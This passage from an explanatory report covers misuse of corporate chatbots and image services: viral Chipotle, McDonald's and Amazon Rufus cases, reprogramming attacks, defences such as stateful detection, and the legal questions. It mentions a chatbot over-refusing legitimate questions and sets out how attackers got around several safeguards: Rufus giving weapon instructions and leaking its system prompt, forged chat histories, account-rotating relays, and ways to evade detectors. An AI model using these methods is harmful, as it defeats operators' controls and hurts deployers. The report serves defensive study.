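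*Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, a Gizmodo article from June 4 (Wright, 2026), reports that the developer Maksim Soltan worked out how Pepper's chat window communicates with its servers and published software that let other programs use Pepper as a language model. Another developer, Rob Dezendorf, then built Pepper into a copy of OpenCode, a free coding tool, and called the result ChipotlAI Max. By that day the project had 824 stars and dozens of copies.

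According to Wright, Chipotle quickly changed its service so that this no longer worked. The article cites no source for the change and quotes nobody from Chipotle. The other accounts disagree about the timing. *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) quotes the project's own page on June 5 as describing Pepper as "still live", although the page may have been out of date. A Korean summary of an online discussion, devday.kr's *Chipotle AI 챗봇 'Pepper'의 코딩 능력 활용*, reports that the project's team announced that Chipotle had patched Pepper. If Chipotle had fully fixed the problem by March 24, a project built afterwards should not have worked. Chipotle may have first restricted the chat window and closed the direct route later, but no source confirms this.

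The available information about Pepper's technology doesn't show whether it could write new Python programs on request. Wright and the project page both say that Pepper runs on Amelia, a conversation system from the company IPsoft. Chipotle launched Pepper in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and a scripted ordering bot of that period could not have written such programs. Chipotle or IPsoft could have added a language model later, but Chipotle has not said whether either did.

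Hou and colleagues' survey doesn't settle the question either. They included Pepper among the 64 services because they found code designed to use it, which doesn't show that Pepper answered. By most accounts, Pepper had stopped working for this purpose by November, when they took their snapshot, so a count of code paths can overstate current misuse.

Pepper probably did write code for outsiders for some time in the spring of 2026. Two developers published software that would have been pointless otherwise, and hundreds of people took an interest in it. The viral image could still have been fake even if Pepper did write code. But Chipotle's denial covered more than the image, and none of these accounts describes an independent test of Pepper. Some caution is also warranted because Dezendorf told Wright that the project "started as a joke" and hoped it might lead to a marketing deal with Chipotle.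 A dated recording of a test by someone with no stake in the answer, or Chipotle's own server records, would be much better evidence.

### McDonald's: no good evidence

The McDonald's story began in much the same way, with posts claiming that the company's support assistant, supposedly named Grimace, would debug Python programs. One post advised readers to stop paying for Claude. Fast Company reported in April 2026 that the claim had reached 1.6 million views on X, but that the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof. Those posts therefore provide only one piece of evidence, regardless of how many people saw them.

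A source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no sign of the exploit and that the images were believed to be fraudulent. This is weak evidence too, because the source is anonymous and the company would benefit from the denial. But nobody seems to have produced stronger evidence that the exploit was real, such as working software or a journalist's own test.

Some security companies have nevertheless treated the story as fact. In *McDonald's Chatbot*, an article on the site of the AI-security company NeuralTrust, Pignati (2026) states that users got the assistant to write code and that Chipotle and the supermarket chain Alcampo had the same weakness. The article cites DEV Community, a site where programmers publish their own posts, and a post there, *Why McDonald's AI Started Coding*, tells the same story about all three companies. NeuralTrust updated its article in October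 2026, six months after Fast Company's report, and still presents the incident as real. Readers who find the claim in several places could easily think that several people had checked it.

### Amazon's Rufus: repeatedly demonstrated

The evidence for Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, is much better. On July 9, 2024, two researchers at Lasso Security saw a post by Jay Phelps that showed Rufus going off topic. Two days later, they published the results of their own tests in *Bad Rufus* (Dror and Lanyado, 2024). Lasso sells protection for language-model products, but *Bad Rufus* describes the requests they made and shows screenshots of the replies.

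Amazon's Rufus gave Dror and Lanyado instructions for an incendiary weapon without their using any trick, and suggested shops for the materials. It refused to say where to buy acid, but when they asked for acid and a T-shirt together, it listed places to buy acid and declined to help with the T-shirt. When they asked what they would need for a robbery, it refused in its written reply but displayed suitable products underneath. Dror and Lanyado suggest that the way Amazon combined its safeguards with product search caused some of this behaviour. They also obtained Rufus's system prompt and security instructions by asking a few simple questions. Rufus then answered requests it had previously blocked.

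Only some of these examples count as unintended tasks. Rufus is meant to sell products, so the acid and robbery examples are failures to enforce a ban on certain products. Phelps's example and the weapon instructions are closer to unintended tasks, since they involved using a shopping assistant as a general source of answers.

Later accounts have changed the story slightly. Fast Company places the T-shirt and acid exchange between late 2025 and early 2026, at least a year after Dror and Lanyado published it. Citing Lasso, it also says the exploit ran up large processing costs. Dror and Lanyado wrote only that such misuse can be expensive, and they measured no costs at Amazon.

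The weakness still existed in 2026, however. In a post on X from March 6, a user got Amazon's assistant to answer a modelling question about converting sensor data for robots. Tom's Hardware identified the assistant as Rufus and found that its formula was correct. Later that month, CX Foundation published another off-topic exchange, supplied by the analyst Ian Jacobs. Other examples online included a short program for producing Fibonacci numbers and a complete recipe for spaghetti bolognese. CIO.com then reproduced the misuse, making the Amazon case the only one of the three viral cases that a news organisation is known to have tested.

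These people may not all have been talking to the same assistant, since CIO.com calls it a customer-service bot and the X post calls it customer support. Reddit users also claimed that the underlying model was Anthropic's Claude, while Tom's Hardware says Rufus uses several language models. Either way, ordinary customers could get an Amazon chatbot to do off-topic work in 2024 and again almost two years later. The number who did so is unknown because Amazon hasn't published a figure.

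The security company Tenable demonstrated a different problem with Rufus by getting it to recommend Pepsi as a healthier alternative to Coca-Cola. Rufus was still giving shopping advice, so Tenable was trying to distort its normal work rather than give it a new task.

### Older chatbot incidents

Lists of chatbot embarrassments tend to mix misuse with ordinary malfunctions, but CX Foundation's collection includes a clear example of an unintended task. In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the delivery company DPD, could not reach a human through its chatbot, and asked it to swear and to write a poem about how bad DPD was. It did both. DPD corrected the chatbot and blamed a faulty system update. In effect, the company accepted that the exchange was genuine, which Chipotle and McDonald's never did.

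In December 2023, Chris Bakke told a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree with everything a customer said, then got it to agree to sell a Tahoe for one dollar. The dealership did not honour the sale. Bakke manipulated the chatbot's answers about selling cars, its normal subject, so the case is closer to Tenable's Pepsi experiment than to using a chatbot for free programming help. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount without being manipulated.

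Beauchamp was annoyed, and Bakke's dollar car was a stunt. Neither was trying to save money on a model, which fits the suspicion that many off-topic requests have little to do with token prices. But people post exchanges because they are funny, so public cases will overrepresent jokes. Someone who uses a shop's chatbot for homework every evening has no reason to post about it, so that kind of use is less likely to appear in public cases.

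### No known case of reprogrammed image services

There are no public reports of anyone outside research using a computed pixel pattern to make a commercial image service perform a new task. The known attempts on paid services are experiments, such as the medical-image tests by Tsai and colleagues in 2020 and the satellite-photo tests by Zhang and colleagues in 2026. Elsayed and colleagues' 2018 example of a spammer using such a pattern to solve captchas is still hypothetical.

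None of the 30 methods in Hou and colleagues' survey involves a computed pattern either, but they looked only for software that repackages language models. A similar search for reprogramming code would find the researchers' own programs and independent copies of them. As with the freeloading survey, we couldn't tell from the published code whether anyone had used it against a service.

Reprogramming could also be harder to notice than chatbot misuse. A provider would see a paying customer who sends odd-looking pictures and gets ordinary labels back. It would have to inspect the pictures or compare the customer's queries to detect the misuse, and it might not publish what it found. The attacker would have even less reason to publish, especially if the new task was illegal.

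Still, there are good reasons to think such attacks are rare. In the 2026 satellite-photo test, a free network running on the researchers' own computer did better than both methods of reprogramming the paid service. Anyone who wants a picture sorted into unusual categories can also ask a chat assistant that accepts images.

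## Which technical defences work?

A provider can try to prevent unintended tasks by changing the model, returning less detailed answers, comparing a customer's queries with one another, or limiting what a chat product will do. Researchers have tested some of these defences, mostly on their own copies of models. Others come from security guidance and have no published test against this kind of misuse.

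### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is one of the most common defences against adversarial examples. Developers add such examples to the training data with their correct labels, so that the network learns to give the right answer despite small changes meant to mislead it. Elsayed and colleagues computed a frame that reprogrammed an Inception V3 network trained this way to read digits. The reprogrammed network read 97.52% of new digits correctly, compared with 97.53% for a reprogrammed version without adversarial training.

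Adversarial training teaches a network to keep calling a goldfish a goldfish when someone alters the photo slightly. A person who reprograms the network doesn't need it to make a particular mistake about a goldfish. A visible frame can also change pixel values as much as the image format allows, far more than the changes used in training. Elsayed and colleagues add that the protection may apply only to photos like those the network learned from, and not to pictures of digits. They did not test these explanations separately. Trying fainter programs on the hardened network, for example, would have shown how much the size of the change matters.

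Adversarial training also tends to make a network somewhat less accurate on ordinary photos, so a provider who used it against reprogramming would give honest customers a worse service for no measured benefit.

### Random, updated and narrower models

A provider can also make the network less predictable. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) proposes a network that changes at random while in use, so that an attacker has no fixed structure to exploit. Zheng, Feng and colleagues point out in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) that the developers of this defence tested it only against reprogramming with white-box access. Random switching might also disrupt a black-box search, because two nearly identical queries could get different scores for reasons unrelated to the attacker's change. The attacker could average the scores from repeated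 queries, but this would take more queries. Honest customers might also get different scores for the same photo.

*AI Product Security* (2023), a primer for developers, recommends regular model updates and monitoring for unusual behaviour. Updates could help because a program computed for one network often fails on another. But an attacker could train a new program after each update, and the successful searches for such programs on commercial services in 2020 cost only $11 to $32 each. Honest customers would also have to recheck their software each time.

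Attackers can't use an ability that a model lacks, so a narrower model seems like a more basic solution. But it is hard to tell which abilities an image classifier lacks. Networks trained only on Chinese digits resisted reprogramming in 2021, but Clarifai's two-label model for explicit pictures still learned to sort brain scans somewhat better than chance. A purely linear classifier would be immune to a fixed frame, but it would classify photos poorly.

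The idea is more practical for chatbots. A small language model that writes bad code is little use to someone who wants free programming help, though it may also answer customers' questions less well. Some products don't need open-ended answers. For example, an intelligence test with ten fixed questions was among the hardest applications to misuse in the 2025 tests. A shop could similarly handle order tracking with a form and a database query.

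### Returning coarser scores

The black-box image methods estimate a gradient by comparing the scores for two nearly identical pictures. If the service rounds its scores, most of the differences between them disappear.

Suppose a service returns scores as whole percentages, and an attacker's trial change raises the score for the right answer by 0.05 percentage points. If the unrounded scores are spread evenly, the returned score will change for only about one picture in 20, but by a full point. The average change is still 0.05 points, so the attacker's estimate remains correct on average, but it is much noisier. An equally good estimate would take roughly 20 times as many queries, so a $24 program would cost $480.

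The attacker could reduce this penalty by making larger trial changes, which are more likely to alter the rounded score but measure the slope less accurately. Returning only the top label would hinder the attacker more, but it would not stop every attack. The black-box text programs of 2018 were learned from labels alone, and an attacker can also compute a program on an open model and hope that it also works on the target. An attacker who already has a working program usually needs only the label.

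These are calculations, and no published study appears to have tested rounded scores as a defence against reprogramming. The closest evidence is the failed attempt on GPT-4o, where rounded scores were only one possible cause of the failure.

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, lists obscuring a model's confidence as a control in *Input threats* because many attacks rely on detailed output. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* advises providers of language models to restrict or obscure log probabilities and the setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely.

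Returning only labels, without scores, also limits honest customers. For example, a company can no longer automatically publish photos that score above 95 and send the rest to a human reviewer. The measure also doesn't stop someone from asking a chatbot for a Python program, because that person needs only the text of the reply.

### How stateful detection works

Someone training a black-box program has to send many similar pictures. Stateful detection stores each user's past queries and looks for this similarity. Chen, Carlini and Wagner designed such a detector in 2020 to catch people searching for ordinary adversarial examples, and Zheng and colleagues tried it on reprogramming.

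The detector handles each query in four steps:

1. A small network, the similarity encoder, turns the picture into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The detector measures the distance between this list and the lists for the same user's earlier pictures.
3. It averages the distances to the 50 nearest ones.
4. If the average is below a threshold, it flags the query and the provider can block the account. Otherwise it stores the list and waits for the next query.

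In symbols, it flags a picture *x* if

(1/50) × Σ ‖G(x) − G(x_i)‖ < ρ

where G is the encoder, the x_i are the 50 nearest earlier pictures and ρ is the threshold. Raising ρ catches more attackers but also flags more honest customers.

The detector doesn't compare pixels directly because a slight shift or rotation can change nearly all of them. The encoder instead learns from pairs of ImageNet photos. If the encoder places two photos a distance D apart, the quantity to make small is

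- ½D² if the photos belong to the same class;
- ½ max(0, 1 − D)² if they belong to different classes.

Training the encoder pulls photos of the same class together and pushes photos of different classes at least 1 unit apart. The encoder was only 63% to 64% accurate, but this matters less for catching an attacker whose pictures are nearly identical.

### Why training a program leaves a trail

With 55 random directions, the attacker sends each training picture 56 times, each time in a frame changed too slightly for a person to notice. When the 51st image arrives, the detector can compare it with 50 near-copies.

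Zheng and colleagues simulated such attacks on two ImageNet networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, which they ran themselves. One new task was grading retina photos for diabetic eye disease, with 3,000 training and 2,400 test images. The other was sorting skin lesions into seven types, with 7,800 training and 780 test images. After each detection, they cleared the detector's memory, as if the attacker had lost the account and opened another.

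The tests also included an attacker who first computes a frame on the other network with white-box access, then improves it with a few queries to the target. In the table, "prepared" means this method. The last column gives the number of queries per detection.

| New task | Target | Start | Directions | Accuracy (%) | Queries | Detections | Queries per detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
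| Retina | AlexNet | Random | 55 | 79.25 | 134,400 | 2,266 | 59 |
| Retina | ResNet50 | Random | 55 | 78.17 | 134,400 | 2,237 | 60 |
| Skin | AlexNet | Random | 65 | 79.72 | 51,480 | 980 | 53 |
| Skin | ResNet50 | Random | 65 | 79.11 | 51,480 | 973 | 53 |
| Retina | AlexNet | Prepared | 5 | 79.96 | 14,400 | 208 | 69 |
| Retina | ResNet50 | Prepared | 5 | 77.64 | 14,400 | 193 | 75 |
| Skin | AlexNet | Prepared | 5 | 78.71 | 4,680 | 78 | 60 |
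| Skin | ResNet50 | Prepared | 5 | 75.86 | 4,680 | 73 | 64 |

The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can flag anything, so it can make at most one detection per 51 queries. Zheng and colleagues report detection rates of 85% to 97% of this maximum for the random starts in the table and 68% to 85% for the prepared ones. At these rates, an attacker would lose an account after 53 to 75 queries on average. Even the least exposed attacker would have needed more than 70 accounts.

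The real number of queries could be much higher. The query totals match a single pass through the test pictures (780 × 66 = 51,480), but the paper describes ten passes through the training pictures, which would take over five million queries for skin lesions and 65 directions.

The prepared attacks were easier than most real ones because both networks were trained on the same photos. Zheng and colleagues also don't report how well the prepared frames worked before the attacker queried the target. If a frame worked well enough immediately, the attacker could skip this training, and there would be no search for the detector to catch.

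### False alarms and evasion

The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ImageNet photos sent in random order. At that rate, a customer who labels 2.5 million photos a month would trigger about 2,500 false alarms. The researchers propose blocking an account after one alarm, but a provider could hardly do that without losing its largest customers. It would have to require several alarms before blocking an account, or have someone look at the photos.

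ImageNet photos are also unusually varied. Pictures from a shop that photographs every shoe on the same white table, or from a security camera that sends one every minute, would look much more like an attacker's queries. Zheng and colleagues did not test the detector on real customers' queries. They also did not report how it responds to the same retina and skin pictures without a program, which would have shown how many detections came from the pictures themselves.

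The journal version of *Stateful detection of adversarial reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2023) added a test against an attacker who knows about the detector. The attacker added random noise to every picture to make the queries less alike. Even weak noise, with a variance of 0.001 on the scale from −1 to 1, reduced the accuracy of the finished programs from nearly 80% to about 20%. With 55 directions, the detector still made 47% to 80% of the possible detections. Much stronger noise reduced this to 11% or less, but the programs were then hardly better than untrained ones.

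The weak noise did so much damage because it moved a typical value by about 0.03, while each trial change moved it by only about 0.0003. An attacker could avoid this by adding the same noise to every copy of a picture, so that it cancels out when their scores are compared. Those copies would still resemble one another, but there might be fewer than 50 of them. The journal paper tests only independent noise, so its results may not hold against a more careful attacker. Later work on stateful defences in general found that attackers can often get past the detector by adapting their queries to it.

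The defence is also limited by how many queries the provider stores, and the experiments assumed that it keeps every query forever. If a provider kept only the last 10,000, an attacker could push out the suspicious ones by sending 10,000 unrelated pictures. Zheng and colleagues estimate that doing this 73 times would take 730,000 queries and cost about $1,000 at Google's price of $1.50 per thousand. Opening 73 accounts might be cheaper, depending on what the provider requires at sign-up.

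### Does a finished program leave a trail too?

Someone using a finished program sends each picture only once, so there are no near-copies to detect. But all the pictures share one frame. In the 2018 digit experiments, the frame covered 99% of the image, so thousands of these images would be easy to spot. In the medical experiments, it covered only about 20%.

Zheng and colleagues tested the detector only on queries used to find a program, but their prepared attacks suggest that finished programs might also trigger it. With five directions, each picture appeared only six times, so at least 45 of the 50 nearest neighbours had to come from other pictures or earlier passes. If there was only one pass, as the query totals suggest, images of different retinas in similar frames were close enough to trigger the detector. It is unclear whether the frames or the retinas made them similar.

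A provider could check directly whether a customer's pictures all have the same border, which would be simpler than training an encoder. But this check would also flag a shop that puts its logo around every product photo. An attacker could respond by alternating between several frames, or by using a method such as BlackVIP that makes a new pattern for each picture. Hiding the program in an ordinary photo would help the attacker only if they also varied the photo.

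### Protecting a chatbot's conversation history

Checking queries for similarity does little to prevent chatbot misuse, because one off-topic question is enough. Deployers can instead make sure the model receives the right instructions and can identify who wrote each message.

Some of the website plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied let visitors forge earlier messages, which was the clearest flaw they found. A plugin can prevent this by keeping the conversation on its own server, or by having the server sign each genuine message with a secret key and reject any message without a valid signature. Neither method hinders honest visitors. Both block the forged messages behind most of the successful attacks in the study, but not ordinary requests, including ones disguised as part of the chatbot's job.

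Kaya and colleagues told the makers of all eight affected plugins about the flaw in October 2024. Four replied within three days. The maker of the most widely used plugin moved message handling to its servers by December. Another left the flaw in place because, it said, some customers' workflows depend on changing messages, but its plugin now logs a warning when it detects forged ones. The others had not fixed the flaw when the researchers wrote their paper.

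### Hardened prompts and tools

A hardened system prompt explicitly lists what the chatbot must not do. In local tests by Kaya and colleagues, chatbots whose prompts forbade unrelated tasks never wrote a program in response to an ordinary user message. The most widely used plugin has since adopted hardened prompts that specifically forbid coding. The researchers think this was probably a response to abuse reported by users. If so, the change is indirect evidence that people were asking these chatbots for code.

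The researchers did not measure how often the stricter prompts made chatbots refuse legitimate questions. Such refusals can be common with some models. In the 2026 tests of narrow assistants, GPT-4o mini refused about a third of the questions it was supposed to answer.

Even with hardened prompts, attackers using ordinary messages could still misuse the water-bottle assistant's notification tool in 37% to 38% of attempts. Kaya and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite the instructions for each tool. The model added a general rule to ignore anyone who asks for the tool or tries to change its settings, and specific rules such as using only the channel and topics the deployer had chosen. In the repeated experiments, attacks succeeded 40% to 75% less often. If the same reduction applied to ordinary messages, 10% to 23% of attempts would still succeed.

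A setting that never needs to change is safer in ordinary code than in the model's instructions. If the code always sends notifications to the same channel, no input to the model can redirect them. The code can also reject any topic that is not on the deployer's list. This design limits what the tool can do, so it doesn't suit an assistant that has to write to many different people.

The same researchers built a tool, UGCBuster, to keep customer reviews and comments out of the text a chatbot learns from. It groups the parts of a web page by their position in the page's code and uses a language model to identify which groups contain visitors' writing. On 30 pages from ten online shops, it found the right sections with one false alarm, at about five cents a page. If a shop excludes all reviews, however, its chatbot can't tell customers what other buyers thought.

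### Topic filters

A topic filter checks a message before it reaches the main model, or checks the reply before the user sees it. A simple filter might look for programming terms, while a more flexible one uses a second language model to check whether the question is on topic. The 2025 tests of popular applications showed that the second model can be manipulated in the same way as the first. There is little published data on how often filters catch off-topic requests to real chatbots or block legitimate ones.

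Even a good filter may not be worth having. In the earlier example, a chatbot has 100,000 sessions a month, of which 5% are off-topic and use 2,000 tokens each. At $5 per million tokens, a filter that blocks 90% of the off-topic sessions and wrongly blocks 2% of the others would save $45 a month and block 1,900 legitimate sessions. If the filter is itself a language model that reads every message, running it could use up the savings. The calculation is different for a chatbot that runs an expensive model or can spend money, because a single session may cause real damage.

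### Sign-in and usage limits

Many chat products already require users to sign in. According to Hou and colleagues, the provider's server typically checks the user's credentials and remaining allowance before running the model, then charges the request to that account. This works well against a single heavy user but less well against someone with many accounts, because every request can pass the check while the total far exceeds one person's allowance.

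Freeloading software shows how people try to get around these controls. One project, Antigravity-Tools-LS, goes through a list of accounts for Google's coding product Antigravity and uses the first one with allowance left. Another, Aurora, needs no account because it uses the access that ChatGPT gives to people who have not signed in. Hou and colleagues traced 1,588 paths and found that 195 had code for dealing with access challenges, the checks a service makes before it accepts a request. The code shows that programmers thought these checks worth getting around, but not how often the attempts succeed.

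Hou and colleagues suggest that providers test their checks on direct requests to the server, automated browsers and the provider's own desktop programs, the three routes the projects use. A check that exists only in the chat window does not stop software that bypasses it. Stricter sign-up rules, such as asking for a payment card, would make extra accounts harder to open, but would also annoy people who only want to ask a shop about an order.

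### OWASP's guidance on unbounded consumption

OWASP uses "unbounded consumption" for the risk that users run up excessive costs or exhaust a language-model service. The recommendations in its 2025 entry on this risk include limits on input size, requests per user and the time a request may take, but the entry doesn't measure how much misuse these limits prevent.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks on August 3. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security-software company, unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. The new entry concentrates on the difference between what a request costs the attacker and what it costs the victim. It says that counting requests is no longer enough and calls for three further controls:

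- limits that count tokens or cost;
- caps on total spending;
- circuit breakers, which stop an agent automatically when it exceeds a limit.

The higher rank reflects practitioners' concern more than recorded incidents, because a vote among practitioners counted for three quarters of the ranking and a collection of 7,714 incidents counted for one quarter. Neither the vote nor the incident data shows which controls work.

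A token limit can distinguish between users whom a request limit would treat alike. A user who asks 20 support questions of 250 tokens each uses 5,000 tokens, while one who sends 20 programming requests of 2,000 tokens each uses 40,000. A limit of 20 requests would allow both. A limit of 10,000 tokens would stop the second user after five requests without affecting the first.

A spending cap is the only one of these defences that works the same however a request is worded. If the software checks the cap before every call to the model and allows for the longest possible reply, the bill cannot exceed it. But the cap limits only the deployer's loss, so it doesn't stop a forbidden task that costs little or protect an image service whose customers pay for every query.

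A cap shared by all users also lets one person use up the allowance and shut everyone else out. Kaya and colleagues checked 200 websites in September 2024 and found 37 with a visible chatbot that did not work. Of these sites, 13 had run out of their OpenAI quota. They don't say why, and some owners may have stopped paying. Separate limits for each user would avoid the problem, provided the deployer can tell users apart.

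## What do terms of service and the law forbid?

Providers and deployers can restrict unintended tasks through their terms of service, the contract for using a product. If someone breaks the terms, the company can close their account or sue. Computer-crime law may also apply. These rules apply much more clearly to people who resell access than to someone who asks a shop's chatbot for a Python program.

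### What 62 services restrict

Hou and colleagues found terms for 62 of the 64 services in their freeloading survey. They checked these terms, linked policies and trial-offer conditions for rules on five practices.

| Practice | What it covers | Services that restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated access | Using scripts, automated browsers or unofficial programs to send prompts or collect answers | 57 (91.9%) |
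| Redistribution | Relaying the model's answers to other people or programs, free or for payment | 50 (80.6%) |
| Evasion of limits | Getting around quotas or access controls, for example by switching accounts or giving a false location | 49 (79.0%) |
| Account sharing | Lending an account or passing on a login token | 48 (77.4%) |
| Multiple accounts | Using extra accounts, or claiming trials and sign-up credits repeatedly | 35 (56.5%) |

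These counts combine two codes: "prohibited", for clauses that ban a practice for everyone without special permission, and "conditional", for clauses that ban it only for a particular purpose or situation. For instance, a ban on providing the service to any third party is coded as prohibited, while a ban on commercial resale is coded as conditional because it does not cover a free relay. Of the 62 services, 58 prohibited at least one practice outright.

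The researchers marked a practice "not stated" if they found no rule on it, and warned that this does not mean it is permitted. Of the 12 services whose terms did not mention redistribution, 11 still prohibited at least one of the other practices. Qoder and Z.ai Chat, for example, banned automated access and evasion of limits, so a relay that depends on either breaks their terms.

Deciding whether a term is a prohibition or a conditional limit is partly a legal judgment, and the researchers do not report how often two reviewers agreed. They define freeloading as a breach of the provider's conditions, but chose their 513 projects by what the code does. Four services did not outright prohibit any of the five practices, so software that uses those services may break only a conditional rule or none at all.

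### Does an off-topic question break the terms?

The five practices don't include asking an off-topic question. Someone who types a programming question into a shop's chat window and reads the answer isn't using a script, sharing an account or reselling anything.

Chipotle's terms, as Wright quotes them, forbid users to alter or modify its services except as reasonably needed for their intended purpose, but typing a question doesn't alter or modify the service. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) summarises Google's API terms at the time as rules against reverse engineering, disrupting the servers, keeping permanent copies of content, copying or reselling it, and misrepresenting its source. None of these rules depends on the topic of a query. But these are extracts from long documents, and a clause elsewhere could limit a service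 to its intended use.

Some companies limit what their models may be used for. OpenEvidence restricts non-medical use of its medical chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). The company accused a competitor of impersonating a medical provider to get around the restriction, so the rule may depend more on who the user is than on what they ask.

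A company can enforce a limit like this by closing the user's account, but this doesn't work against a visitor without one. To sue that visitor for breach of contract, the company would have to show that the visitor had agreed to the terms, which is harder for a chat window open to anyone than for a service that requires customers to sign up.

### When is access a crime?

Computer-misuse law differs between countries. In the United States, the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which covers practically any computer connected to the internet. It forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. For years, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether people broke this law if they had permission to use a computer but used it for a forbidden purpose.

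In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court largely settled whether using permitted computer access for a forbidden purpose violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Van Buren, a police sergeant, had taken money to search for licence-plate information in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to get the same information for police work. The three dissenting judges compared his conduct to trespass by someone who is allowed onto land for one purpose but uses that permission for another.

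The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a briefing for Congress, illustrates the rule with two folders. A user who is allowed to open Folder Y does not break the law by opening it for a bad reason, but might break it by opening Folder X, which is off limits to them. Asking a public chatbot an off-topic question is more like opening Folder Y, because the company lets anyone send messages, even though it didn't intend them for that purpose. So even if the terms allowed only shopping questions, asking for a Python program would probably not be a federal crime.

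In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers can close off part of a computer or whether a contract can too. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employer that forbids staff to open the games folder on their work computers but does not lock it. This example is hard to apply to a language model, which has no separate folder for Python because the same weights produce all its answers. A hidden system prompt looks more like closed-off information, so extracting one may carry more legal risk than asking for code.

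In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, the law professor Kilovaty (2024) argues that some prompts amount to unauthorised access. These prompts are worded to defeat a model's content restrictions and obtain, for example, malicious software. Kilovaty treats the restrictions as a barrier made of code and compares the prompts to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a request to reach data that is off limits. Kilovaty concedes that a court might see the restrictions as a mere "speed bump".

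The comparison with SQL injection is also weaker than it looks, because SQL injection typically reaches stored records that someone has restricted access to, whereas a chatbot's restrictions are largely training and written instructions that make some answers less likely. Even if a court accepted Kilovaty's argument, it might cover someone who disguises a programming task to get past a system prompt that forbids coding, but not someone who openly asks a chatbot with no such ban, like the ACME assistant, to write code.

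### Reprogramming a paid image service

Siva Kumar and colleagues applied the CFAA to a customer who reprograms a paid image service. They concluded that the customer does not break the rule on unauthorised access if courts read it narrowly, because the queries do not bypass any technical barrier. A year before the Van Buren decision, they correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would read the rule narrowly.

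They saw more risk in another part of the law, which forbids knowingly sending a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of a system or its data. They thought reprogramming met this definition at first sight, because the special queries count as code or commands and impair the system.

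This conclusion is doubtful. The same paper finds no damage in ordinary adversarial examples, because they delete or corrupt nothing and leave the system usable. The same is true of reprogramming, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, so other customers get the same labels as before. A provider would have a better case if the search for a program sent so many queries that the service slowed down for others, since prosecutors have used this provision against floods of traffic. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) still calls the law's application to adversarial attacks on AI a significant open question.

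A company that sues under the CFAA for unauthorised access must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), an alert from the law firm Cooley. In 2020, Tsai and colleagues paid $23.20 for one of their reprogramming runs on Clarifai's service. A provider that receives its normal price for every query would have trouble showing a loss, although reasonable costs of responding to a violation can also count.

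Researchers who test services have some protection from prosecution. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) quotes a Justice Department policy from May 2022 under which federal prosecutors should decline cases over good-faith security research. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) has no exemption for research, and the policy does not stop a company from suing.

### Who accesses a service when software sends the requests?

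When someone uses a freeloading program, it may be unclear whether the user or the program's operator is accessing the service. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, ruled on a similar question in *Amazon v. Perplexity* on August 4, 2026. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon's website. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the shop, and won a temporary order against Perplexity in March 2026.

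The appeals court lifted the order. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges treated the assistant as a tool and held that the user was accessing Amazon. Only the user's browser communicated with Amazon's servers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. They limited the decision to the facts before them, and the case continues.

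The reasoning may protect a programmer whose software runs entirely on other people's computers. It helps a relay operator less, because the relay's own server contacts the provider. Cooley notes that the court left room for a different result in such cases.

A relay more closely fits the facts of *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same court decided in 2016. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users willingly gave that company their passwords, and that continuing to access the platform after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorised access. A provider might therefore strengthen its case against a relay by sending a letter first. A letter may not always be enough, however. Soon after *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider another decision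 on that point.

A company that loses under the CFAA can still win under its contract. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts the case of hiQ, which collected public data from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not access without authorisation, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting the data and using fake profiles. The case ended with an agreed judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. Freeloaders who open accounts in bulk could face a similar claim. The court in the Amazon case also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for users.

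In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, warns that if websites set more restrictions through contracts, people could expose themselves to lawsuits without realising it. Goldman also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. Makers of such tools can therefore be liable under some legal theories even when their customers operate the software.

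### The Chipotle project and the problem of damages

Wright asked legal experts about the Chipotle case in June 2026, two months before the Amazon ruling. Joseph DeMarco, a privacy and cybercrime lawyer, did not consider off-topic use of a free public chatbot to be hacking and compared it to taking too many cheese samples at Costco.

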